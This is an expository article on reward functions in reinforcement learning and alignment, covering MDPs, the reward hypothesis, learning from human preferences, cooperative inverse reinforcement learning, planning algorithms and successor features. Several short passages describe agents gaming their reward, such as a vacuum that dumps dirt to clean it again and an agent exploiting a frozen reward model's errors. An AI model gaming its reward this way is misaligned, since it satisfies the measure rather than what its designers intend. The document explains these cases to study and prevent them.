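# Reward functions as a representation of human objectives, and their use in planning

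## What a reward function is and why alignment research uses it

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes in its environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, designers give the agent the goal of maximising the expected sum of these numbers. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, usually use reward functions too, to represent what people want. A planning or learning algorithm then turns the reward function into behaviour.

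A reward function is one of several ways to convey an objective. A person can also demonstrate it, set limits, rank outcomes or write instructions. Whether a reward works better depends largely on what happens when the environment changes or when the reward's numbers are slightly wrong.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the condition as a requirement on the state, which must include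 everything about the past that matters for the future.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows it collects rewards $r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots$, and the return from time $t$ is their discounted sum:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, and it gives the agent an incentive to reach rewards sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a final reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$, which is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

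The value function is the expected return from a state under a given policy, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$. The action-value function, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The reward specifies what the designer wants for its own sake, while the value measures how much of that the agent can expect from a given state onward.

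A robot from the textbook chapter makes the difference plain. It collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. Each can earns 1, and running flat costs 3, because somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Suppose, for illustration, that searching finds 2 cans per step and waiting brings 1, that a search drains a high battery to low one time in five, that a search on low battery ends in a rescue two times in five, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. With a low battery the best choice is then the one that earns nothing at once:

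| Action on low battery | Average immediate reward | Value, dock works | Value, dock fails 4 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 14.73 | 11.13 |
| Search | 0 | 14.34 | 11.25 |
| Recharge | 0 | 15.25 | 10.69 |

The values assume that the robot acts optimally afterwards. Only the dynamics differ in the last column. The rewards for cans and rescues are the same, but every value changes, and so does the best action.

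A reward written as $R(s,a)$ can depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so the choice between $R(s)$, $R(s,a)$ and $R(s,a,s')$ is more than the matter of convenience that authors often treat it as. The robot's reward of 0 for searching, for example, is an average over two outcomes, 2 for cans and −3 for a rescue, weighted by their probabilities. A better battery would change those probabilities and make the average out of date, while the rewards on the transitions would still hold.

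### From dynamic programming to the reward hypothesis

This formalism combines two older ideas. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps. The best achievable value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. A decade earlier, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a numerical utility. Murphy accordingly classes the search for a reward-maximising policy as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. Using a reward function adds an assumption, however, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility can apply to a whole course of events, whereas a reward function splits it into a sum of numbers, one for each step.

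Richard Sutton turned the practice into a general claim, the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of ..." maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. This assumes that all considerations trade off on one scale ("scalar"), that good and bad moments add up ("cumulative sum"), and that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes ("expected value").

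The textbook chapter defends the reward hypothesis with examples such as a reward of −1 per step until a robot escapes a maze, or +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at chess. These tasks fit the form well, so they show that it is useful but are little evidence that it fits all goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) has since specified the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas.

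### "Succinct, robust, and transferable"

Alignment researchers also rely on a more practical claim. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who pursues it well. They wanted the reward function because they considered it, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Succinctness, robustness and transferability are separate properties, so each claim needs its own evidence.

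A reward function can be more succinct than a policy. The reward for chess fits on one line, while a policy needs a move for every position. This comparison doesn't count the rules of chess or the search algorithm, which is fair if the agent has both anyway. The advantage looks weaker for a task like driving, where, as The Gradient points out, a designer would have to list every relevant behaviour and weigh each against the rest. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave that difficulty as their reason for learning the weights from an expert.

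Calling a reward function "robust" can mean two things. The first is that an agent can still use the reward to work out what to do when a disturbance puts it in a situation no demonstrator ever visited, where a copied policy offers no guidance. The second is that small errors in the reward make the agent's behaviour only slightly worse. The contrast with policies suggests the first meaning, but alignment also needs the second.

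A transferable definition remains good under new dynamics. The can-collecting robot shows both the appeal and a limitation of this claim. If the dock starts to fail and the robot keeps its old policy of recharging on low battery, its expected return from the low-battery state is 7.83. If it replans using the same reward, it gets 11.25. The new plan is to search until the battery dies and then be rescued, which is right only if the penalty for a rescue really is 3. Had the designer set it to 4, the best plan would be to sit and wait for cans. While the dock worked, any penalty above about 0.7 produced the same policy, so nobody could have told from the robot's behaviour whether the designer had chosen the right one. Ng and Russell identified the general problem at the outset: many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including the function that is zero everywhere.

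### Why alignment research took up the form

Reward functions are attractive mainly because they let researchers divide the alignment problem in two. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines that problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and splits it into learning what to achieve, which the reward covers, and learning how to achieve it. A chess program that earns points for captured pieces may find ways to take pieces and still lose the game, so the textbook chapter advises designers to reward only the win. Similarly, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

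The split helps developers diagnose misbehaviour, because they can ask whether the reward was wrong or whether the agent failed to optimise a correct one, which Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap. It also lets the agent outperform the user, who only has to judge results. This depends on judging being easier than doing, which Leike and colleagues explicitly assume. They also argue briefly that a suitable reward always exists, since one could take the set of all acceptable histories and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set. The argument is sound but of limited use, because such a reward depends on the whole history, so it is not a Markov reward on the original states, and somebody would still have to specify the set.

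A reward also plugs into algorithms that already exist. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train agents on tasks for which nobody had written a reward. People watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network $\hat r$, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by the formula

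$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of clip $\sigma^1$ or $\sigma^2$. Meanwhile standard reinforcement learning algorithms trained the agent on the predicted rewards. To check the method, Christiano and colleagues took Atari games and simulated robotics tasks with a known reward and hid that reward from the agent. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback sufficed for most of these tasks, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that few people could demonstrate on its joints or define in an equation. The comparisons had to continue during training, because an agent facing a frozen reward model learned to exploit its errors. Developers later carried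 this recipe over to language models.

The third reason concerns evidence. People reveal what they want in many ways, and a reward function gives all of them a common target. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made this precise. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and use a "grounding" function $\psi$ to translate each option into something the robot could do. The probability of the choice, given a reward $r$, is then

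$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

with $\beta$ standing for how reliably the person picks the better option. For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and the formula reduces to that of Christiano and colleagues. For a demonstration, they are all the courses of action the person could have shown. An off-switch fits as well: the person could press it or do nothing, so pressing it is evidence that stopping here beats whatever the robot was about to do. Even a hand-written reward counts as a choice, namely of a function that gave good behaviour in the environments its designer had in mind, and the robot need not trust it elsewhere.

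Because every signal is evidence about the same $r$, a robot can multiply the probabilities and update one belief. It can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons became better once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward. The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent given the reward, and the result depends on the robot's model of the person. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

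Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already questioned that model's assumption that the demonstrator is passive. A robot that watches someone make coffee should aim to get coffee for that person, not for itself, and a person who knows the robot is watching has reason to teach it. They therefore proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the human and robot share a reward function but only the human knows its parameters $\theta$.

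In one example, paperclips are worth $\theta$ each and staples are worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.52$, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Demonstrating the task as well as possible is therefore not always the best way to convey the reward.

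Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational.

### Other ways to write down an objective

Rewards have at least eight rivals, some of which can also work alongside them:

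- A policy states directly what to do in each state, and behavioural cloning obtains one by copying a demonstrator.
- A value function tells the agent how good each state or action is in the long run, with the dynamics of one environment already worked in.
- A goal state names the situation to reach, which Murphy writes as a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.
- A logical formula picks out the acceptable courses of events, such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C".
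- A constraint sets a limit that the agent must respect however much reward it could gain by crossing it.
- Several rewards side by side keep, say, speed and safety as separate numbers and leave the trade-off open.
- A ranking orders policies or outcomes from worse to better without saying by how much.
- A written text sets out principles or instructions in ordinary language and relies on the system to interpret them.

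## Planning theory: how a reward and a model of the environment give a plan

To act on a reward function, an agent has to plan, which means computing a good policy from the reward and a model of the environment's dynamics. An agent with a copied policy skips this step, so the case for using rewards depends partly on how hard planning is and what benefits it brings.

Take an agent at a fork in front of a river, with a goal on the far bank. A bridge takes it to the goal in one move with probability $p$, and otherwise it falls in. A road takes three safe moves. Each move costs 1, the goal pays 10, a fall costs 10, either outcome ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. The two routes are then worth

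$$\text{bridge: } -1 + 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 11 \qquad \text{road: } -1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times (10 - 1) = 5.39$$

In dry weather, $p = 0.95$, so the bridge has a value of 8 and is better than the road. Ice reduces $p$ to 0.7 and the bridge's value to 3, which makes the road better. We can compare whole policies here because there are only two. With $N$ states and $M$ actions, there are $M^N$ deterministic policies, which is over a million for ten states and four actions.

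### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Bellman's optimality equation avoids this comparison by splitting the problem into one step and everything after it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

For each action, the planner adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over the possible next states. The value of the current state is the highest of these averages. This gives one equation per state, and the optimal value function $V^*$ is the only solution to these equations, as Murphy notes. An agent that has $V^*$ and the model can act optimally by looking one step ahead.

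Since $V^*$ appears on both sides, the planner cannot simply calculate it from the right-hand side. Value iteration, which Bellman published in 1957, starts from a guess $V_0$, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess $V_1$, and repeats. If the first guess is zero everywhere, $V_k$ is the best return that the agent could collect in $k$ steps. On the icy river the sweeps go as follows:

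| Sweep | Last stretch of road | Middle stretch | Fork, by bridge | Fork, by road | Best choice at fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 3 | −1 | bridge |
| 2 | 9 | 7.1 | 3 | −1.9 | bridge |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 3 | 5.39 | road |

After one sweep, only the last stretch of road has a value that reflects the goal. The second sweep uses that value to update the middle stretch ($-1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 7.1$), and the third updates the fork, where the plan switches from the bridge to the road. A fourth sweep changes nothing, so the values solve the Bellman equation.

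Most environments contain loops, so the values approach $V^*$ without reaching it exactly. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey first published in 1995, gives the rule of stopping once no value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2\gamma$ in a sweep, which guarantees that the resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal from every state. A good first guess of the values reduces the number of sweeps needed. Potential shaping adds the discounted change in some function of the state to the reward, which has the same effect as using that function as the first guess.

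Value iteration needs more sweeps for patient agents, whose discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. Littman and colleagues construct a problem with only three states in which one action brings no penalty at first and then a penalty of 1 per step forever, while the other brings a single penalty slightly smaller than the first action's discounted total. Each sweep adds only one more step of the recurring penalty to the estimates, so value iteration wrongly prefers the first action for about 22 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 460 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

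Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, takes fewer rounds, but each requires more computation. It computes the exact value of the current policy by solving $N$ linear equations, then switches every state to the action that looks best given those values. After each round, the policy is at least as good as before, and the process ends when no switch helps. Switching all states together matters because, in a family of problems that Littman and colleagues describe, a version that switches one state at a time goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ policies before it finds the best one.

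### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

A planner can also search over how often the agent does each thing. For a given policy, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with visits at time $t$ discounted by $\gamma^t$. This is the policy's occupancy measure. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward averaged over next states, the planning problem becomes

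$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s'$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in $x$, so this is a linear programme. Littman and colleagues state it in terms of costs and interpret $x$ as a flow, in which whatever leaves a state must have started there or arrived through a transition. Any $x$ that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a policy, which the planner recovers by dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total flow through $s$.

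The expected return is the dot product of occupancy and reward. In the river example, the road's three moves have occupancies of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 and rewards of −1, −1 and 9, which again gives 5.39. An agent that tosses a coin between the routes has half of each route's occupancy and therefore the average of their expected returns, which is why randomising between two policies never gives a higher expected return than the better one.

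In this formulation, the dynamics determine the constraints, which fix the set of achievable occupancies, and the reward determines the objective. If the reward depends only on the state and action, changing it can change which achievable occupancy is best but not which occupancies are achievable. Only a change in the dynamics can alter that set. If the reward for an action varies with the next state, the dynamics also affect the objective, because $R(s,a)$ is an average over next states.

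Every linear programme has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual of the occupancy programme is to find the smallest numbers $V(s)$ that satisfy $V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ for every state and action, and its solution is $V^*$. The Bellman equation and the occupancy programme are therefore two ways to pose the same problem.

### Why additive rewards keep planning tractable

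The occupancy programme has $NM$ variables and $N$ equality constraints. General algorithms solve linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, so a planner can find an exactly optimal policy in polynomial time even though the number of policies is exponential. In 1995 Littman and colleagues knew of no algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depended only on $N$ and $M$, not on the number of digits in the inputs. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) reports Ye's later proof that policy iteration has this property for any fixed discount. Value iteration does not have it.

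Two properties make this possible. Rewards add up, so the reward already collected is the same for every continuation and cannot affect which one is best. And because rewards and dynamics are Markov, the reward the agent can still collect depends only on its present state. The planner can therefore store one number per state. Without these properties, it might need one for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

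Many reasonable objectives lack the second property. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the patient should take a pill now depends on when they took the last one. The usual remedy is to add enough memory to the state to make the reward Markov. For the care robot, a counter of hours since the last pill would do. If an agent should get a reward only the first time it reaches a goal, one extra bit is enough, which at most doubles the number of states. An optimal policy for the enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

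Planning takes a lot of computation when the state must record much of the past to make the reward Markov. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) consider a drone that surveys gorilla nests, where each place adds less information if the drone has already seen similar ones. The state would have to record every place visited so far, and with 20 places there are over a million possible records for each position of the drone.

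No encoding removes the difficulty in general. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best achievable value for rewards with diminishing returns, even when every action's outcome is certain. When outcomes are random, the plan may be too long to write down, because it may need a separate instruction for each history. These are worst-case results. For milder cases, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) cites algorithms guaranteed to achieve a fraction $1-c$ of the optimum, where the curvature $c$ measures how much of a visit's value other visits can take away and is zero for additive rewards.

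Even when an agent's rewards are Markov at every step, the way people score it can make the best action depend on history. Developers often let a language model attempt a hard problem $K$ times and count only the best attempt. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) shows that ordinary planning can fail under this scoring because the best choice can depend on earlier results. Suppose an agent has two attempts, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 nine times in ten, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 one time in four. Among plans that ignore earlier results, the best one uses each action once and has an average score of 0.5875. An agent that starts with the safe action, then tries the risky one if the safe one succeeded and repeats the safe one otherwise, averages 0.6075. With many attempts, using the history can improve the average score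 by a factor of about 1.24.

Finding the exact optimum for this criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. But the agent needs to remember only two numbers, the best return so far and the running total of the current attempt. Poiani and colleagues add these to the state and can then compute a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the number of states, actions, steps and attempts. An objective that depends on history may therefore still be manageable if a short summary of that history is enough to plan with.

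### Large state spaces

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can still take too long, because there can be very many states. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are over a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. Murphy calls this the curse of dimensionality. Littman and colleagues point out that the polynomial bound applies to environments whose states are listed one by one. Describing the environment more compactly does not remove the problem. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), even getting within a fixed amount of the optimal value is EXP-hard for MDPs with compact descriptions, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some of them.

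Practical planners therefore plan for only some states. Real-time dynamic programming, which Murphy describes, applies the Bellman update only to the agent's current state, takes an action, and repeats the update at the resulting state. It performs no updates for states the agent never reaches. Thiébaux and colleagues use search methods that extend a partial plan outward from the initial state for as long as time allows and construct only a fraction of the MDP.

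In tree search, the planner uses the model to simulate each action from the current state and its possible outcomes, then the actions that could follow, down to some depth. It estimates future value at the bottom of the tree and works back up, averaging over outcomes and taking the maximum over actions. With $M$ actions and $b$ outcomes per action, a full tree of depth $d$ has $(Mb)^d$ leaves. This number does not depend on how many states the environment has, but it grows exponentially with depth, so Monte Carlo tree search runs most of its simulations on branches that have looked promising so far. DeepMind's AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search with the known rules of board games, and its successor MuZero used it with a learned model.

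Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, is common where actions are continuous, as in robotics. The controller searches for a good sequence of actions over the next $H$ steps, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes such a controller for heating and cooling buildings. It first tries actions whose effects are most uncertain, to learn about the building, and trains several neural networks to predict what happens next. It then uses these networks to compare many action sequences by their predicted rewards. Planning again after every step corrects for unexpected results, but a controller that compares fixed sequences tends to undervalue options whose benefit depends on reacting to later observations.

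A limited horizon can also make a correct reward look wrong. On the icy river, a planner that looks two moves ahead and counts everything beyond them as zero has the same value estimates as the second sweep above. It rates the road at −1.9 and crosses the bridge. It does so because its search stops before the goal at the end of the road, but an observer might conclude that the designer had set the penalty for falling too low. Searching one move further fixes the problem, as does using a good value estimate for the states where the search stops.

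### Replanning when the dynamics change

Suppose the agent learned to cross the river in dry weather, and then the bridge ices over. People still want the same things, so the rewards stay the same, but $p$ drops from 0.95 to 0.7.

| What the agent uses | Bridge looks worth | Road looks worth | Choice on ice | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | – | – | bridge | 3 |
| Old action values | 8 | 5.39 | bridge | 3 |
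| Reward and updated model | 3 | 5.39 | road | 5.39 |

The copied policy doesn't record why the bridge was good. The old action values allow a comparison between actions, but they are based on the dry-weather value of $p$. Both lead the agent onto the bridge, which yields 2.39 less than replanning. An agent without a model could eventually correct its action values from experience, but on ice 30% of its crossings would end in the river.

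Replanning does not always help. The routes have equal value when $20p - 11 = 5.39$, or $p \approx 0.82$. If wet weather lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.85, the old action values are wrong, but the bridge is still the better route and the copied policy loses nothing. Replanning from the reward gives better results than the copied policy only if the dynamics change enough to change the best action somewhere along the way.

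The advantage also depends on the accuracy of the model. A planner whose model still has $p = 0.95$ will choose the bridge on ice, as the copied policy does. If it accounts for the ice but estimates $p$ at 0.85, it values the bridge at 6 and makes the same mistake. An estimate of 0.8 is also too high, but it leads the planner to choose the road. An error in the model does harm when it reverses the order of the options, which even a small error can do near the break-even point. Jeen warns that learned simulators are always approximate and can be badly wrong outside their training data. A change in the dynamics often takes an agent into such conditions.

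The reward also has to give arriving and falling separate numbers. A single average for stepping onto the bridge, which is 8 in dry weather, would be wrong on ice, just as the can-collecting robot's average for searching would be wrong with a new battery. Even a planner with a perfect model would then cross the icy bridge.

### New rewards under fixed dynamics

In the reverse case, the environment stays the same but what people want from it changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its products vary. Even without a model, an agent in this situation can reuse much of what it has learned about the consequences of its policies.

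Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of each transition, $r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$. At the river the features could record moves, arrivals at the goal and falls, with weights $w = (-1, 10, -10)$. Writing $\phi_k$ for the features of the transition $k$ steps from now, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \phi_k \cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \phi_k\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

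where every expectation is conditional on starting with $s$ and $a$. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum. What remains, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total of each feature. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. The same weights that turn present features into a reward turn expected future features into an action value.

In dry weather the two routes have these successor features:

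| Route | Moves | Arrivals | Falls | Value if a fall costs 10 | Value if a fall costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Road | 2.71 | 0.81 | 0 | 5.39 | 5.39 |

If the agent has to carry something fragile and the penalty for a fall becomes 100, it can multiply the stored features by the new weights to find that the road is now the better route, without simulating either one.

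An agent can learn $\psi^\pi$ in the same way as an ordinary value function, because successor features satisfy a Bellman equation of their own with $\phi$ in place of the reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big]$$

If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, $\psi^\pi$ holds the discounted number of visits to each state. Peter Dayan introduced this special case in 1993 as the successor representation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the simplest form of an occupancy measure. Multiplying it by the reward gives the policy's value, as in the linear programme.

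Any single reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, since the reward itself could be the only feature. The assumption becomes restrictive when new rewards arrive, because the features must already cover whatever people come to care about. If nobody recorded noise as a feature, no choice of weights will produce a preference for quiet routes. An agent can still use the weights that best approximate the new reward, and *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends some of the performance guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features.

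Successor features evaluate old policies under a new reward, but none of those policies need be good at the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore combine them by generalised policy improvement. Given stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, the agent computes the value of each action under each policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the list:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

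From every state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the best stored policy for that state. To see why, let $Q_{\max}$ be the highest stored value for each state and action. After any first step, the new policy chooses an action whose $Q_{\max}$ is at least as high as the value any stored policy could obtain from there. Looking one step further ahead therefore never lowers the estimate below $Q_{\max}$, and as the lookahead is repeated, the estimate converges to the true value of the new policy. If the stored action values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

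The new policy can outperform every stored policy, because it can follow one in one part of the environment and another elsewhere. It can also miss good plans. Suppose the new reward values a visit to a shop that lies two turns off the road, and every stored policy heads straight back to the road after a wrong turn. The successor features for the first turn predict no visit to the shop, so the agent predicts that the detour will only reduce its total reward and never takes it. A planner with a model would simulate both turns and find the shop.

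Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best possible policy for the new task. If the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights $w_j$ and their values are exact, the loss on a task with weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector. An agent should thus do well on a task close to one that it has already solved. The bound is loose for larger changes. Raising the cost of a fall from 10 to 100 moves the weights by 90, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the formula permits a loss of more than 1,800 in a problem where no policy can earn even 10. The actual loss is zero, since the agent switches to the road.

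### What replanning costs

Whether an agent should keep a reward and plan from it, or keep something it has already computed, depends on what is likely to change and how quickly the agent has to act.

| What the agent keeps | If the dynamics change | If the reward changes | Work to choose an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy | may be out of date | may be out of date | look it up |
| Action values | out of date where affected | out of date where affected | compare the actions |
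| Successor features of several policies | out of date where affected | apply new weights | one dot product per policy and action |
| A reward and a model | update the model and replan | replace the reward and replan | a search or several sweeps |

The amount of computation can differ greatly between methods. With ten stored policies, four actions and three features, generalised policy improvement takes 120 multiplications per decision. One sweep of value iteration over 1,000 states with four actions takes about four million multiplications if every state can lead to every other. Following a stored policy requires neither the model nor these multiplications, which matters for a robot that has to react within milliseconds.

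The additional work allows an agent to find behaviour it has never stored. Di Ventura and colleagues use this to define zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must handle a new reward immediately after training. They exclude planning because a planner constructs new behaviour from a model, whereas a zero-shot agent has to extract its policy from what it has already learned. That extraction can also take time, and under generalised policy improvement the computation grows with the number of stored policies. They therefore treat such searches as borderline cases and reserve the strictest sense of zero-shot for methods whose computation does not grow in this way.

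An agent can also plan in advance and store the resulting policy, so its later decisions take little computation. But it will have the same difficulty on ice as an agent that copied someone else's policy, unless it kept the reward and a way to update its model.

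## Representation theorems: which objectives a reward can express

Before an agent can plan, someone has to write the objective as a reward, but some objectives have no Markov reward that expresses them. The set of such objectives depends on how much of each objective the reward has to capture.

If the objective is a single deterministic policy $\pi^*$, some reward can always express it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give one that is +1 when the agent takes the action $\pi^*(s)$ and −1 when it takes any other. This reward only restates the policy, so it has the same weaknesses. If a designer wrote it for crossing the river in dry weather, it would reward the agent for stepping onto the bridge, and an agent that replanned in icy conditions would still cross.

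Most work therefore requires a reward to do more than identify the optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) asks for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training may produce, because agents rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal quickly identifies the best policy but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never moving. One can also rank courses of events instead of policies, an approach that has produced the most general theorem.

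### Five axioms for preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries, where each lottery is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. $A \succsim B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that they are equally good. These preferences are defined independently of the environment, which together with a policy determines how likely each history is. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories of length $n$ is at least as good as the other's for all sufficiently large $n$.

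Four of the five axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Take three histories at the river, in which the agent crosses by the bridge, arrives by the road, or falls in:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. Someone who prefers the bridge to the road and the road to a fall must prefer the bridge to a fall.
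- Independence: mixing two options with the same third one does not change their order. Someone who prefers the bridge to the road must also prefer a coin toss between the bridge and a fall to a coin toss between the road and a fall.
- Continuity: if one history is best, one worst and one in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. With the numbers used earlier, the designer is indifferent between the road and a bridge that holds with probability 0.82.

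The numbers in a utility function come from the continuity axiom. If a fall has utility 0 and a successful crossing has utility 1, giving the road utility 0.82 means that the agent is indifferent between the road and a gamble with a 0.82 probability of crossing successfully and a 0.18 probability of falling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. The preferences determine $u$ except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely.

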